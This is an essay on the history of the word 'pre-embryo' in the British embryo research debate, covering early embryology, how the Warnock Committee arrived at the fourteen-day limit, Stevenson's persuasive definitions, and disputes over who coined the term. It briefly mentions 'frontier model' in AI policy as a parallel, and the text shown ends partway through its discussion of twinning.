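# The term "pre-embryo" in the British embryo research debate, and defined categories in AI policy

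## What was the argument over embryo research about?

"Pre-embryo" is a name for the product of human fertilisation up to about day fourteen. British supporters of embryo research adopted the word in the 1980s, while Parliament was deciding whether to allow laboratory experiments on human embryos. The fourteen days matched the period in which they wanted research to be lawful. Opponents answered that it was an embryo from the start and that the new name disguised this. Parliament permitted the research in 1990, with a fourteen-day limit, and scholars have disagreed since about how much the word influenced that decision. The case bears on other fields where people write rules around newly defined categories, including AI policy, where several laws now depend on the label "frontier model", meaning the most capable general AI models.

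### The first fifteen days

Development starts when an egg and a sperm unite to form a single cell, the zygote, whose nucleus holds chromosomes from both parents. The Warnock Committee, the government inquiry that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired from 1982 to 1984, gave British legislators their account of this process in the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984). The committee explained that the zygote is totipotential, meaning that it can develop into all the tissues of the body as well as the placenta and the membranes that surround the fetus. Over four to five days it moves down the fallopian tube into the uterus, dividing on the way into two cells, then four, eight and sixteen. At the two-cell and four-cell stages, each cell keeps that full potential. If the cells of a two-cell embryo separate,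 each may grow into an embryo of its own, and identical twins can begin this way.

Until the eight-cell stage, development relies mainly on material from the egg. The embryo's own genes switch on between the four-cell and eight-cell stages, according to *Early human development and stem cell-based human embryo models* (Shahbazi and Pasque, 2024). Soon afterwards, the cells draw together into a blackberry-shaped cluster called the morula. At around the twenty-cell stage, fluid collects inside the cluster, and it becomes a hollow ball called the blastocyst.

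In the blastocyst, the cells begin to specialise. The outer layer goes on to form the placenta. A clump of cells inside, the inner cell mass, then separates into two groups, one of which produces all the tissues of the fetus while the other contributes to the yolk sac. A blastocyst ready to implant has about 200 cells, many of which will never be part of a baby. The cells' roles are not yet final, though. Shahbazi and Pasque note that human cells from the outer layer can still turn into inner cells at this stage, unlike mouse cells.

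The blastocyst begins to implant in the lining of the uterus on about the sixth day and finishes by day eleven to thirteen. Many embryos never implant. Development stops if no inner cell mass forms, and a blastocyst that fails to implant is lost at or before the woman's next period. The committee called the wastage very high, both in the body and in the laboratory.

While the blastocyst implants, a second fluid-filled space opens within the inner cell mass, leaving a plate of cells, the embryonic disc, between two cavities. On the fourteenth or fifteenth day, cells heap up in a line at one end of the disc. This line, the primitive streak, marks the start of the body plan. The disc now has a head-to-tail axis, and its cells begin to form the layers from which the organs develop. Sometimes two streaks form in one disc, and this is the last point at which identical twins can arise. The neural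 groove, an early step towards the spinal cord, appears by day seventeen.

The committee used "embryo" in two senses. It took the embryonic stage to begin at fertilisation and last six weeks. But it also wrote of the "embryo proper", the small group of cells that becomes the fetus, as distinct from those that form the placenta and membranes. In this narrower sense, no embryo can be identified until roughly the end of the second week. Much of the later quarrel over "pre-embryo" concerned the difference between these two senses.

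### Why a birth in 1978 left a gap in the law

In July 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). *The beginning of becoming a human* recounts that her fallopian tubes were badly deformed and that she and her husband had tried for nine years to have a child. To bypass the tubes, doctors took a ripe egg from her ovary, mixed it with semen in a dish, and placed the dividing embryo in her uterus.

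For a few days, then, a living human embryo was outside anyone's body, and no British law covered it. The statutes that protected unborn life all presupposed a pregnancy. The Offences Against the Person Act 1861 and the Abortion Act 1967 governed when a doctor might end one; the Infant Life Preservation Act 1929 protected a child capable of being born alive; an Act of 1976 let a child claim damages for injuries before birth. None of them limited how long a scientist might keep an embryo alive in a dish, or what the scientist might do to it. It was also unclear who owned the embryo. When Lord Glenarthur, a junior health minister, opened a House of Lords debate on the committee's report, he recalled the hopes that the birth had raised and also "some disquiet about where this new technology might lead" (Hansard, 1984).

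The disquiet was about embryos that no woman would carry, which IVF both needed and produced. In *The Oldham Notebooks*, Elder and Johnson counted the treatment cycles behind the first births. Between 1969 and 1978, at least 282 women entered 495 cycles in which the team hoped to collect eggs. The notebooks record embryos in at least 167 of those cycles, 112 attempts to transfer embryos to the uterus, and two healthy babies. In at least 55 cycles, therefore, the team had embryos but transferred none.

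Surplus embryos became routine once IVF became a treatment. Because a single embryo often failed to implant, doctors gave women drugs to ripen several eggs at once, a method called superovulation. At least three-quarters of the eggs usually fertilised. Transferring all the resulting embryos risked a dangerous multiple pregnancy, so some were left over. These "spare" embryos had to be frozen, given to another couple, used for research or discarded.

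Experiments on fertilising human eggs create embryos when they succeed, and so do tests of whether eggs are still usable after freezing. The committee recommended that no embryo used in research be transferred to a woman, so every such experiment would end with the embryo's death. But IVF still had only modest success. At Bourn Hall, the clinic of the IVF pioneers Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, doctors transferred embryos in 762 cases in 1983, and about one in four led to a clinically confirmed pregnancy. According to the Department of Health & Social Security report, most of the committee's members thought that infertility treatment could not have come even this far without embryo research, and could not advance without more of it. They also thought that some disorders, such as Down's syndrome, were impossible to study properly in animals.

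### What people thought an embryo was owed

Whether those benefits could justify the research depended on the embryo's moral status, meaning how far others have duties towards it because of its own interests or nature.

Many of those who wrote to the committee held that an embryo has the same status as a child or an adult from fertilisation onwards. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* separates two arguments for this view that are often confused, one that the embryo is already a human life and the other that it has the potential to become a person. On either argument, harmful research on embryos is wrong for the same reason that nobody may perform a harmful experiment on a child for the sake of other children, and an embryo can no more consent than an infant can. Three of the committee's sixteen members dissented from its report on this ground. *Potentiality switches and epistemic uncertainty*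 quotes their view that it is wrong to create something with the potential to become a human person "and then deliberately to destroy it". People who took this position did not deny that a ban would slow or stop useful work, but they thought the principle mattered more.

Critics of the view that embryos have a full right to life point out that many embryos die naturally and that few people mourn them. The lack of mourning shows something about people's attitudes, but neither fact shows that killing an embryo is permissible, just as a high rate of infant death would not excuse killing infants. Twinning is harder to answer, because an embryo that may still become two is not obviously one individual with a claim to protection. *Moral uncertainty in bioethical argumentation* observes that several countries that forbid embryo research, including Austria and Poland, accept the loss of embryos in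 IVF treatment. It is difficult to see how their laws could do so if they gave embryos a full right to life.

On a second view, moral status grows as the embryo and then the fetus develops, so ending its life requires increasingly strong reasons. *Two kinds of embryo research* describes this gradualist view as the most common one. The committee found a similar view more widespread in its evidence than the belief that embryos count for nothing. On that view, the human embryo deserves more respect than a laboratory animal, but one may weigh that respect against the expected benefits of research. Gradualism has old roots, some of them religious. Thomas Aquinas, for example, held that killing a fetus is homicide only once a rational soul has entered it. The weakness of gradualism is that it doesn't specify how much an embryo is worth at each stage. Some gradualists give the newly formed embryo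 a little value and others none, so two gradualists can disagree completely about an experiment on a ten-day-old embryo.

Others thought that an embryo at this stage is owed little or nothing. They held that moral status comes from capacities such as feeling pain or being self-aware, and that a cluster of cells without nerves has none of these. They also denied that an embryo in a dish has much potential, since it cannot develop unless somebody puts it into a uterus. This view easily permits research, but the point at which protection begins depends on which capacity matters. If it is the ability to feel pain, protection begins well before birth. If it is self-awareness, newborn babies seem to lack it too, and few people accept that newborns are owed little or nothing.

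People in all of these camps could largely agree on the biology, including every date in the embryological timetable, but they disagreed about how to treat the embryo. The committee recognised this and described questions such as when life begins as "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements". A new name for the embryo can influence both kinds of judgement at once, so it helps to distinguish what different kinds of definition do.

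### Describing, stipulating and persuading

The statement that the primitive streak appears on day fourteen or fifteen is a description, and observation under a microscope could show it to be wrong. The committee's decision to count the first six weeks after fertilisation as the embryonic stage was a stipulation, which fixed the meaning of a term for one document. A stipulation can be clumsy or useful but not false, and it does little harm as long as readers remember that somebody chose it.

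The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson identified a less innocent kind of definition in "Persuasive Definitions", published in *Mind* in 1938 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Charles Leslie Stevenson*). A persuasive definition changes what a familiar, emotionally charged word describes, usually by making a vague word more precise, but keeps its emotional force, so that people's attitudes shift to something new. In Stevenson's example, two people discuss a mutual friend. One says the friend lacks culture, having had little education and knowing few books. The other replies that the friend is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has a deeper culture than many educated people. Both admire culture, and the second speaker has redefined the word so that this admiration applies to the friend. Stevenson added that people may do this without knowing it.

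CNRS's *Persuasive Definition*, a reference entry from the French national research centre, contains a good objection to the way Stevenson told the story. Stevenson treated only the newcomer's definition as an attempt to persuade, but the first speaker also relies on a definition, the traditional one, and uses it to exclude the friend. Similarly, a person who insists on "embryo", or on "unborn child", for a cell one day after fertilisation has also picked an emotive word.

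"Pre-embryo" does not fit Stevenson's account exactly, because it was a new word that carried no established feelings. Its effect was on the older word "embryo". If "pre-embryo" covers the first fourteen days, then "embryo" covers less than it did, and any protectiveness people feel towards embryos no longer obviously extends to what is in the dish. A broader label for such cases is "strategic terminology", which means words that people choose at least partly for their effect on a dispute, whether or not the words are also accurate.

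Piciocchi and Martinelli (2016), in *The change of definitions in a multidisciplinary landscape*, give death as an example of a definition that changed to suit a purpose. The law once defined it by the heart and lungs, and later by the brain. Nothing about dying had changed, but surgeons needed the new definition to transplant organs. They also discuss "cis-genic", a name for plants modified with genes from stock that breeders could already cross with them by conventional means. The word marks a real difference from "trans-genic" plants, which carry foreign genes, but its promoters also hoped it would win the plants lighter regulation in Europe. Showing that a term suits somebody's purposes is therefore only a start on judging it. Four further questions help to judge any category that people coin during an argument.

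1. Who coined it? A term that one side introduced during the dispute calls for a closer look than one that was already in the textbooks, although neither origin makes it accurate.
2. What does it place inside or outside concern? A category with a date or a number in it will leave some things just over the line, and one can ask whether they differ from their neighbours in any way that matters morally.
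3. Does the decision depend on it? One test is to put a plain description in its place, such as "a human embryo less than fourteen days old", and see whether the argument is still as convincing.
4. Who can change it? Parliament can amend a definition in a statute, after a debate and a vote. A profession can drop a word from its journals without asking anyone, and a company can rewrite its own rules overnight.

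## How did the Warnock Committee arrive at fourteen days?

The fourteen-day figure was published three years before the Warnock Committee first met. In the United States, federal rules prevented the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) from funding research on human IVF until a board had advised on its ethics. The Ethics Advisory Board gave that advice in *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). After eleven public hearings and more than 2,000 letters and other submissions, the board concluded that the human embryo deserves "profound respect", though not necessarily the full rights of a person. It found laboratory research on embryos acceptable under several conditions. One was that researchers should not keep an embryo alive beyond fourteen days after fertilisation, the stage at which the board considered implantation normally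 complete.

The board carefully defined "acceptable" to mean that the research was ethically defensible, though open to reasonable disagreement, not that it was clearly right. But the commentary beneath the conditions contains no argument for stopping at the end of implantation.

It is unclear whether the British committee took its number from the Americans. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019), by the sociologist Sarah Franklin, is the fullest account of the British decision and does not trace the number to them. The two bodies also had different reasons. The British committee thought that implantation ended between the eleventh and thirteenth days, and in its final report it relied mainly on a different event, the appearance of the primitive streak. That two bodies reached the same number for different biological reasons is some reason to doubt that the biology alone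 produced it.

Franklin worked from declassified files that she found in a government repository in Burnley, Lancashire, in January 2016 after a ten-year search. She and the physiologist Martin Johnson had also interviewed Warnock and the committee's joint secretary, Jenny Croft, in 2008. The files are incomplete, and the minutes seldom record who said what. They are better evidence of what members read and decided than of what changed their minds.

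### The papers for 9 November 1983

The committee met eighteen times between October 1982 and June 1984. Its expert on embryos was Anne McLaren, who directed the Medical Research Council's Mammalian Development Unit and had joined after the scientist Walter Bodmer could not. McLaren had worked on the subject for decades. In 1958 she and John Biggers transferred mouse embryos from laboratory culture into females, and some of the offspring grew up and bred. At the committee's second meeting, in November 1982, she gave her colleagues a talk on early development that Warnock still remembered more than thirty years later.

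Members meant to discuss embryo research in October 1983, but surrogacy and sex selection took up the day. In a memo afterwards, Croft told other civil servants in the committee's secretariat that Warnock had confided that she personally had no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage. Croft thought Warnock still recognised that strong public feeling required controls, and probably a cut-off point. If the memo is accurate, Warnock started from the need for a limit that the public could accept, rather than from a belief that an embryo gains some claim to protection at two weeks.

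On 9 November, fifteen of the sixteen members spent the whole day on the subject. The first agenda item was a one-page count of letters to the government, MPs and the committee. Eight correspondents supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected specifically to experiments on embryos.

The count was a poor guide to national opinion because people who are content rarely write to an inquiry. Franklin notes that nobody knew in 1982 whether most of the public supported IVF or embryo research. Croft also later remembered the letters as milder than the table suggests. She recalled that most correspondents were happy with the kind of IVF that had helped Louise Brown's parents, and that their feelings became "fuzzy" only beyond that. Still, members who favoured research could see that their report would meet organised and determined opposition.

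The secretariat set out the choices in Paper 57, "Experiments on Embryos: Key Questions". Its questions for members included whether scientists should be able to create embryos for research, whose consent they would need, and whether a new public body should license the work. It listed three possible cut-offs: five to six days, when implantation begins; eleven to twelve days, when it ends; and fourteen days, for which Franklin's summary of the list gives no biological event.

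The secretariat observed that people who proposed such limits tended to start from practicalities, such as how long a scientist could keep an embryo alive in a dish, and not from a view that the embryo was different before and after. It called the cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary", since a technical breakthrough could remove the reason for them. If members wanted a limit that would still hold as laboratory methods improved, they needed to find a change in the embryo itself.

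### How the meaning of "embryo" narrowed

At their first meeting, members had agreed to treat the embryonic stage as beginning at fertilisation. Paper 57 repeated this, but the secretariat added in brackets that, strictly speaking, the zygote passes through the morula and blastocyst stages before anyone can identify the embryo proper as a distinct group of cells. The added sentence called this earlier time the "pre-embryonic period". Franklin suspects that somebody inserted it in a hurry, because it is clumsily written and conflicts with the agreed definition.

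Paper 59 carried the distinction further. Most of it surveyed what researchers might do with embryos, from watching them grow to testing drugs and, in the distant future, growing replacement organs. But a two-page appendix, Annex A, covered the stages of development after fertilisation, and in it the meaning of "embryo" changes from one paragraph to the next.

The annex first used "embryo" broadly. Each cell of the earliest embryo might itself become "a complete embryo", so the word covered everything that grows from the fertilised egg. In the paragraph on the blastocyst, the writer identified the cells "from which the embryo will be formed", so "embryo" now meant something that had yet to form. The next paragraph excluded the rest of the blastocyst because it would contribute no cells to "the embryo, fetus or child". Finally, the writer traced the embryo to the embryonic plate alone, also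 called the embryonic disc. Members read that most cells of the "pre-implantation embryo" would form the placenta and membranes "but not … the embryo proper".

The main biological point is correct, but the meaning of "embryo" has shifted. After the first lines, a reader would think that there was an embryo in the dish, but by the end the same reader could think that there was only material from which an embryo would later come. A plain description would avoid that second impression by saying that a few cells of a ten-day-old embryo will give rise to the fetus and the others will support it. An opponent of research could accept this description, because the few cells that matter are in the dish along with the rest.

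A hand-drawn diagram of twelve numbered pictures accompanied the text. The last three showed the embryonic disc forming, from different angles and at different scales. Franklin argues that this gave members the qualitative change that Paper 57 had lacked, and that the December decision followed the annex almost exactly. That seems slightly too strong, because the diagram ended at about day eleven, before the primitive streak appears. Members could have taken from it a reason to distinguish earlier from later embryos, but not the number fourteen.

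The missing step may have been in a paper by McLaren called "Where to Draw the Line?", which nobody has found. The October minutes mention the paper, and the secretariat later noted that it described all the developmental landmarks that people had proposed as limits. Croft told Warnock that the paper already covered most of what there was to say. She added that the secretariat had deliberately not proposed a line, because it would be wrong for officials to steer members on so central an issue.

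Franklin thinks it very likely that McLaren's paper was the basis of Annex A and of the committee's whole strategy. There is good evidence that McLaren supplied the landmarks. She published an article with the same title and a very similar argument in 1984, and she wrote the section on early development in the final report. Her connection with the annex is less certain. The handwriting on the diagram is not hers, and parts of the diagram look like cuttings from a photocopied textbook. Jeremy Metters, the other joint secretary, could not remember who had made it when Franklin asked him in 2016. In a 2018 interview, Warnock gave more weight to McLaren's talk of November 1982 than to any paper.

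### From a landmark to a number

The November meeting ended without agreement on a figure. Croft was still delighted and called it the committee's most constructive meeting so far. She wrote to the Home Office that the cut-off would probably be well under the twenty days its Chief Inspector had suggested.

Members chose the number on 8 December. According to the minutes, some of them proposed fourteen days because they felt that scientists widely regarded it as reasonable. The minutes then record two biological facts in its favour: by that day an embryo in the body would have finished implanting, and the primitive streak would just have begun to form. Members settled on the words "Not beyond the completion of the implantation stage or 14 days post fertilisation" and also wanted a reference to the primitive streak.

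The formula was untidily drafted because, on the committee's own dates, implantation could be complete up to three days before the fourteenth day, so its two halves did not describe the same moment. The fourteen-day limit also appears to have had supporters before members had decided which biological event should justify it.

The government published the final report on 18 July 1984, as Hansard records. In the chapter on research, the committee listed the limits that organisations had proposed. The British Medical Association favoured fourteen days, while the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Physicians preferred the end of implantation. Some groups wanted research to stop when implantation begins. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists would have allowed research up to seventeen days, when early neural development begins.

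Others weighed only benefits against harms, and so wanted a limit based on the capacity to feel pain. They would have set it at about twenty-two days, when the neural tube begins to close, or later, when the nervous system starts to function, less a few days to be safe. The committee did not rebut this argument in the chapter, but in its foreword it had rejected the idea that a calculation of benefits and harms could settle the matter, because people also have strong feelings about the acts themselves.

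In its brief explanation, the committee took the primitive streak as "one reference point in the development of the human individual", noted that most authorities put its appearance at about fifteen days, and chose a slightly earlier date. Croft remembered a discussion about individuality in which Warnock herself intervened. Until the streak appears, nobody can tell whether a disc will produce one individual, twins or nothing, and Croft believed that this persuaded most members that fourteen days was "as good a cut-off point as any".

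Yet three paragraphs earlier in the Department of Health & Social Security report, the committee had stated that no part of development is more important than another, and that development stops unless every stage happens normally and in sequence. There was therefore no single biological stage at which to end research, but the committee thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". The two passages are compatible if one reads the streak as a convenient marker chosen for moral and political reasons, but they conflict if one reads it as a natural division between two kinds of embryo.

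Warnock supported the first reading when Franklin and Johnson interviewed her. She said McLaren had given the committee a rationale for choosing that day, but "the essential thing was to have a line". A developmental point was not enough by itself, because another scientist might call a different point more important, or someone might claim that a particular embryo was developing late, whereas nobody could dispute a count of days. She also denied that the committee had claimed an embryo changed completely at two weeks, saying it had "just told the story of the development of the embryo".

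These are memories from twenty-four years later, and people tend to remember old decisions as more deliberate than they were. But the published recommendation supports hers. The clause that limits research gives a number of days and does not mention the primitive streak. It also excludes any time the embryo spends frozen, which settles a possible dispute over counting. *The Warnock Report and the 14 Day Rule*, from the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that supports people affected by infertility and genetic conditions, attributes the proposal to Warnock herself and gives the same reason, that a successful law depends on certainty.

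Croft was more critical of the result. She told the interviewers that there isn't really a point at which the embryo becomes special, so the justification for fourteen days was "a bit tortuous". The committee could not simply say that nobody was able to keep embryos alive for longer, because some "clever person" would eventually manage twenty-one days. It therefore needed a different kind of reason, but she did not think the one it found was intellectually sound in the long run.

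The committee adopted the narrowing in Annex A only in part. According to the same Progress Educational Trust article, Warnock recalled that members dropped the notion of a "pre-embryo" stage because it might imply that the embryo was insignificant, or absent, before a certain point. Consistent with this, the committee recommended legal protection for "the embryo of the human species" from fertilisation onwards. Anyone experimenting on a two-day-old embryo would need a licence, and working without one would be a crime. A licence could permit research only up to two weeks.

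### What the dissenters objected to

Seven of the sixteen members dissented on embryo research. Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker opposed all experiments on embryos. Scott Baker, Anthony Dyson, N. Edwards and Wendy Greengross accepted research on embryos left over from IVF treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. Thirteen members therefore supported some research, and nine of them also supported creating embryos for it. None of the seven dissenters proposed a different number of days.

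In print, Carriline, Marshall and Walker based their dissent from the line on the embryo's potential, which a sperm or an unfertilised egg does not have alone. The embryo has that potential on the first day, so the primitive streak is irrelevant to their argument. They agreed with their colleagues that science cannot reveal when a person begins, and called this a decision "made in the light of moral principles", but they did not think the decision mattered to the case. Warnock later remembered the only dissenters differently, as people who thought, on religious grounds, that an embryo's life was sacred from the start.

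They also denied that a ban would stop progress. Surgeons had improved heart transplants through animal research and by trying to save each patient, and had never intended a patient to die for the sake of knowledge. Doctors could improve IVF in the same way. The comparison is fairly good for methods of treatment, but weaker for research into fertilisation itself or into disorders that animals do not share, where there may be no treatment to attempt.

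The three also predicted that if Parliament allowed research on spare embryos, doctors would be strongly tempted to produce more than a patient needed, and "'Spare' would become a euphemism". They expected the time limit to weaken too, and pointed out that some people were already asking for more than fourteen days.

The other four dissenters thought it inconsistent to grant the embryo a special status and then create one with no chance of implanting. They could accept research on a spare embryo because doctors had made it to try to treat a patient. This reasoning draws on the doctrine of double effect, under which a harm that would be wrong to intend may be permissible as a side effect of doing something good. The majority replied that a spare embryo and a specially created one have the same moral status and the same prospects, since neither will go into a uterus. It added that spare embryos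 were often poorer specimens, because doctors rightly transferred the best ones to patients. The committee split nine to seven on this question, a much closer division than on the fourteen-day limit.

### Was the line arbitrary?

Critics of the report called the limit arbitrary and the distinction behind it spurious. Franklin replies that they misunderstand the purpose of such a line. Scientific facts have to be interpreted, and a legislature that wants to allow an activity within limits has to set those limits somewhere. A line can work without being the only defensible one, as long as people can understand it and the authorities can enforce it. She even counts the arbitrariness as an advantage, because laws have to be changeable to last. *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*, from the campaign group Center for Genetics and Society, quotes a related point that the American law professor Henry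 Greely made in 2016. He wrote that lines need to be drawn, "especially when" they do not naturally exist.

The need for a countable limit is a good answer to anyone who asks why the limit is fourteen days and not thirteen. Most laws that set an age or a speed are open to the same complaint, and hardly anyone thinks they should be abolished for it. But that answer does not work for people who wanted no research at all, because a complete ban is also a clear line, and it is even easier to enforce since nobody has to count days. Nor does it show why the committee should have preferred fourteen days to twenty. To choose among these options, members had to judge how much an early embryo matters compared with the benefits of research, and how much public opposition a law could survive.

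Part of the limit's value was reassurance, and a limit that Parliament may extend whenever scientists have good reason to ask is less reassuring. The three members who opposed all research had warned of this. The committee itself wrote in its foreword that people want "some barriers that are not to be crossed", and Warnock was still proud of the limit in old age. In the Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock*, an academic lawyer and an embryologist who visited her say she called it "the most important thing about the report".

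Franklin does not think the committee justified the limit well. She says the biological argument made agreement possible but was also its weakest link in the longer term. In her view, the real grounds were social. Members thought that society would benefit from IVF and embryo research, that permission required a limit, that the limit had to be clear and enforceable, and that it should express a shared moral ideal. By presenting the limit as if it rested on biological fact, they gave these principles too little credit. She suggests that future laws could state such principles openly and so avoid the "disingenuity" of a supposed basis in biology.

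Franklin nevertheless described Warnock and McLaren's work as a masterclass in strategic policy design, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Event Review Sarah Franklin Talking Embryos Changing Public Perceptions of Embryo Research*. *The 14 day rule and human embryo research*, a later book that she wrote with the lawyer Emily Jackson, cites the attention to social expectations as a main reason the rule has lasted so long.

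The charge of disingenuity is only partly fair to the published report. Anyone who read the chapter on research could learn that no stage stood out biologically and that the committee wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety. The charge fits Annex A better, where successive uses of the word "embryo" introduced a value judgement about which cells matter. It also partly applies to the way the committee presented its conclusion, because a reader who remembered only the primitive streak would think scientists had discovered where the line belonged.

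## Who coined "pre-embryo", and did the biology support it?

The Warnock Committee separated early development from the embryo proper, but its report did not use the word "pre-embryo". Many people have since credited the word to the committee or to McLaren. Ferrer Colomer and Pastor (2012), in *The preembryo's short lifetime*, trace it to Clifford Grobstein, an American developmental biologist. He used it in a *Scientific American* article on IVF in June 1979, a month after the Ethics Advisory Board published its report. A lawyer, John McNaughton, had used the word in print in 1960, in an article about the privilege against self-incrimination, but he did not explain it.

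Grobstein used three labels for the early embryo: "preimplantation embryo", "pre-embryo" and "preperson". He argued that before implantation the embryo was not yet a single individual, because it could still become twins, and that it had the same moral status as other human cells and tissues. "Preperson" is plainly a moral label, and although "pre-embryo" looks like a biological one, it appeared alongside a claim about the embryo's moral status from the beginning.

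The word did not catch on at first. Grobstein left it out of his articles on the subject in 1982 and 1985, and even out of a 1985 letter to *Nature* defending embryo research. He did not use it again until 1986. Ferrer Colomer and Pastor suspect that he had invented it on the spur of the moment. Their history of the word is detailed but partisan. They think embryos deserve unconditional respect and that the word "is not associated with anything real". Some of their claims about Britain also conflict with the Warnock files.

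### How the word reached British guidelines

Ferrer Colomer and Pastor report that no author used the word for several years after 1979. But the committee's secretariat wrote of a "pre-embryonic period" in 1983, and McLaren mentioned the noun in her 1984 article "Where to Draw the Line?". Franklin reports that McLaren contrasted the "early embryo" with the "definitive embryo", which emerges after two to three weeks, and noted that for the early embryo "the term pre-embryo is sometimes used". So some people were already using it, though McLaren doesn't seem to have been keen on it. Neither history establishes whether the British usage came from Grobstein.

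McLaren's 1984 argument was moderate. She called fertilisation an important landmark because it fixes the genetic constitution of one or more future adults, but she held that the definitive embryo does not start to develop until the embryonic plate has formed. A reader could accept all of this and still say that the dish held an embryo from the first day, since McLaren herself used the phrase "early embryo".

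The politics changed in February 1985, when the House of Commons voted by a large majority for a bill that would have stopped the research. In March the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists announced the Voluntary Licensing Authority to oversee IVF and embryo research until Parliament passed a law. In April the physiologist Andrew Huxley wrote in *New Scientist* about the difference between the "embryo", the "embryo proper" and the "definitive embryo". The committee's papers had contained "embryo proper" since 1983, and McLaren had already published "definitive embryo", so Ferrer Colomer and Pastor are wrong to treat these distinctions as a radical invention of that month. Supporters of research began to press the distinction on the public after the vote, but they did not devise it in response to the bill.

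About two months after its creation, the Authority adopted "pre-embryo" in its guidelines for clinics and researchers. The word appeared in *Nature* and *The Lancet* in June 1985, and speakers used it freely that November at a meeting on embryo research at the Ciba Foundation in London. The Authority's first report, published in April 1986, included an explanatory note by the psychologist Penelope Leach. McLaren, a member of the Authority, became the word's most active promoter, which is probably why so many people think she coined it. Ferrer Colomer and Pastor base their account of the word's source on the writer Patricia Spallone, who learned it from McLaren in a private conversation in 1987.

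One of the earliest objections came from David Davies, a member of the Warnock Committee who was not among the seven who dissented on research. In a 1986 letter to *Nature*, he stated that the committee had not used the term in its deliberations. He accepted that scientists could fairly complain when hostile bills called embryos "unborn children". But he wrote that the scientists who promoted "pre-embryo" knew the research was contentious and were "themselves manipulating words to polarise an ethical discussion". He was nearly right about the committee's deliberations, but the secretariat had used "pre-embryonic period", and Warnock remembered members dropping a "pre-embryo" stage.

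McLaren answered in a letter that *Nature* printed on 17 April. Two weeks later, The Spectator (1986) quoted the letter in a critical leading article, including her admission that, as the committee's only embryologist, "I was wrong in not insisting on a logical and unambiguous term". She explained that she had missed the first meeting, where the other members decided to call every stage from fertilisation onwards an "embryo". She now wrote that the embryo does not exist for the first two weeks. The embryological timetable had not changed since 1984, when she was still calling the same cells an early embryo.

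### What the new definition changed

The definition of "embryo" from that first meeting covered the period from fertilisation to the end of the eighth week of gestation. Doctors usually count gestation from the last menstrual period, about two weeks before fertilisation, so this matches the six weeks in the final report. The Authority excluded the first two weeks after fertilisation from the term "embryo" and used "pre-embryo" for "the collection of dividing cells up to the determination of the primitive streak".

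The Medical Research Council, one of the Authority's founders, had recently read "embryo" in the older way. In its response to the Warnock report, the Council noted that the committee had not defined the word and asked it to confirm that "embryo" meant a viable conceptus developed from a fertilised egg. "Conceptus" is a general term for whatever develops from the fertilised egg, including the placenta and membranes.

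The Authority's definition changed how people could describe the rule, but not what scientists could do in a laboratory. In the committee's vocabulary, scientists with a licence could experiment on embryos for up to fourteen days. In the Authority's, they could experiment on pre-embryos but never on embryos, which sounds like a ban on the research that people had written to the committee to oppose.

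People also disagreed about where the pre-embryo stage ended. The Authority chose the primitive streak. In 1986, McLaren applied the word to everything derived from the fertilised egg until implantation is complete, and kept "embryo" for the small part that first becomes distinguishable at the streak. By the Warnock Committee's dates, implantation is complete one to four days before the streak appears. In an editorial the next year, *Nature* took the Authority to mean an egg that had not yet implanted, which would end the stage even earlier. These differences had little practical effect, because everybody in the argument knew that the limit was fourteen days. But a word that supporters recommended for its precision should have had one agreed boundary.

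### Does it matter that most of the cells become placenta?

McLaren's main argument was based on what the early cells become. In another letter to *Nature*, in 1987, she pointed out that the embryo forms from less than one per cent of the tissue produced by the fertilised egg. The rest becomes the placenta and other structures that feed and protect the embryo. She concluded that "embryo" was no better a name for the earlier stages than "placenta" would be.

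The facts are sound, and she was also right that scientists used "embryo" in two senses. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council described both in a discussion paper, *‘Human Embryo’*. The public commonly uses the broad sense, which covers everything from fertilisation to the fetus, while some scientists use a restricted one, and the two groups misunderstand each other. A speaker who switches between the senses without warning can mislead an audience, as Annex A showed. Using a different word for each sense is a reasonable solution.

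McLaren went further in 1986, though, and claimed that the restricted sense was the traditional one. The broad sense was at least as traditional. Ronan O'Rahilly, of the Carnegie Laboratories of Embryology, replied in *Nature* in 1987 that embryologists who worked with the Carnegie collection of human specimens used "embryo" for the first eight weeks and divided life before birth into only two periods, embryonic and fetal. Ferrer Colomer and Pastor add that "preimplantation embryo" was already a common phrase in the scientific literature before Grobstein's article. The mouse embryos that McLaren and Biggers transferred into females in 1958 can't have implanted yet, so they were not embryos by her later definition.

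A more serious difficulty is that the placenta and the fetus come from the same cell. Until the blastocyst forms, nobody can tell which cells will become the fetus and which will support it. Calling most of this material "really" placenta is therefore a prediction about what its descendants will become. C. Ward Kischer, an American embryologist who campaigned against the word, wrote in 1994 that many cells in the early cluster will end up in the embryo proper, and that we "simply don't know which ones they are."

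J. A. Kiernan, another correspondent of *Nature*, granted in 1986 that "pre-embryo" might be scientifically precise, but objected to using it to suggest that the cells were "anything less than a young feto-placental unit". Kiernan's description seems fair, because the cells as a whole will develop into both a fetus and the tissues that support it. They are not yet a fetus, but they are also more than an early placenta.

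The percentages don't support the prefix, either. McLaren showed that the thing in the dish has parts with different fates, but "pre-embryo" separates an earlier time from a later one. Someone who wanted only to mark the parts could have kept "embryo" for the whole and used "embryo proper" for the cells that become the fetus, as the committee did. Or they could have used "conceptus", which McLaren offered in 1986 as an alternative to "pre-embryo" and used in the title of a 1990 article. Later critics in bioethics suggested "embryo-placenta" and "embryo-fetus", which they thought described the biology without the suggestion of lower moral value that some people heard in "pre-embryo".

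### Does it matter that the embryo can still become twins?

The argument from twinning fits a division in time much better. Writers in the Catholic journal *Theological Studies* had discussed twinning and individuality in 1970 and 1975, before Grobstein's article. Grobstein developed the argument in his book *Science and the Unborn* (1988) by separating two kinds of individuality. Fertilisation creates genetic individuality, because the zygote has a new combination of genes. But identical twins share that combination and are still two people. Developmental individuality, as he called it, arises only when the cells are committed to forming one body, which he placed at the appearance of the primitive streak. Until then an embryo may split into two or, more rarely, fuse with another.

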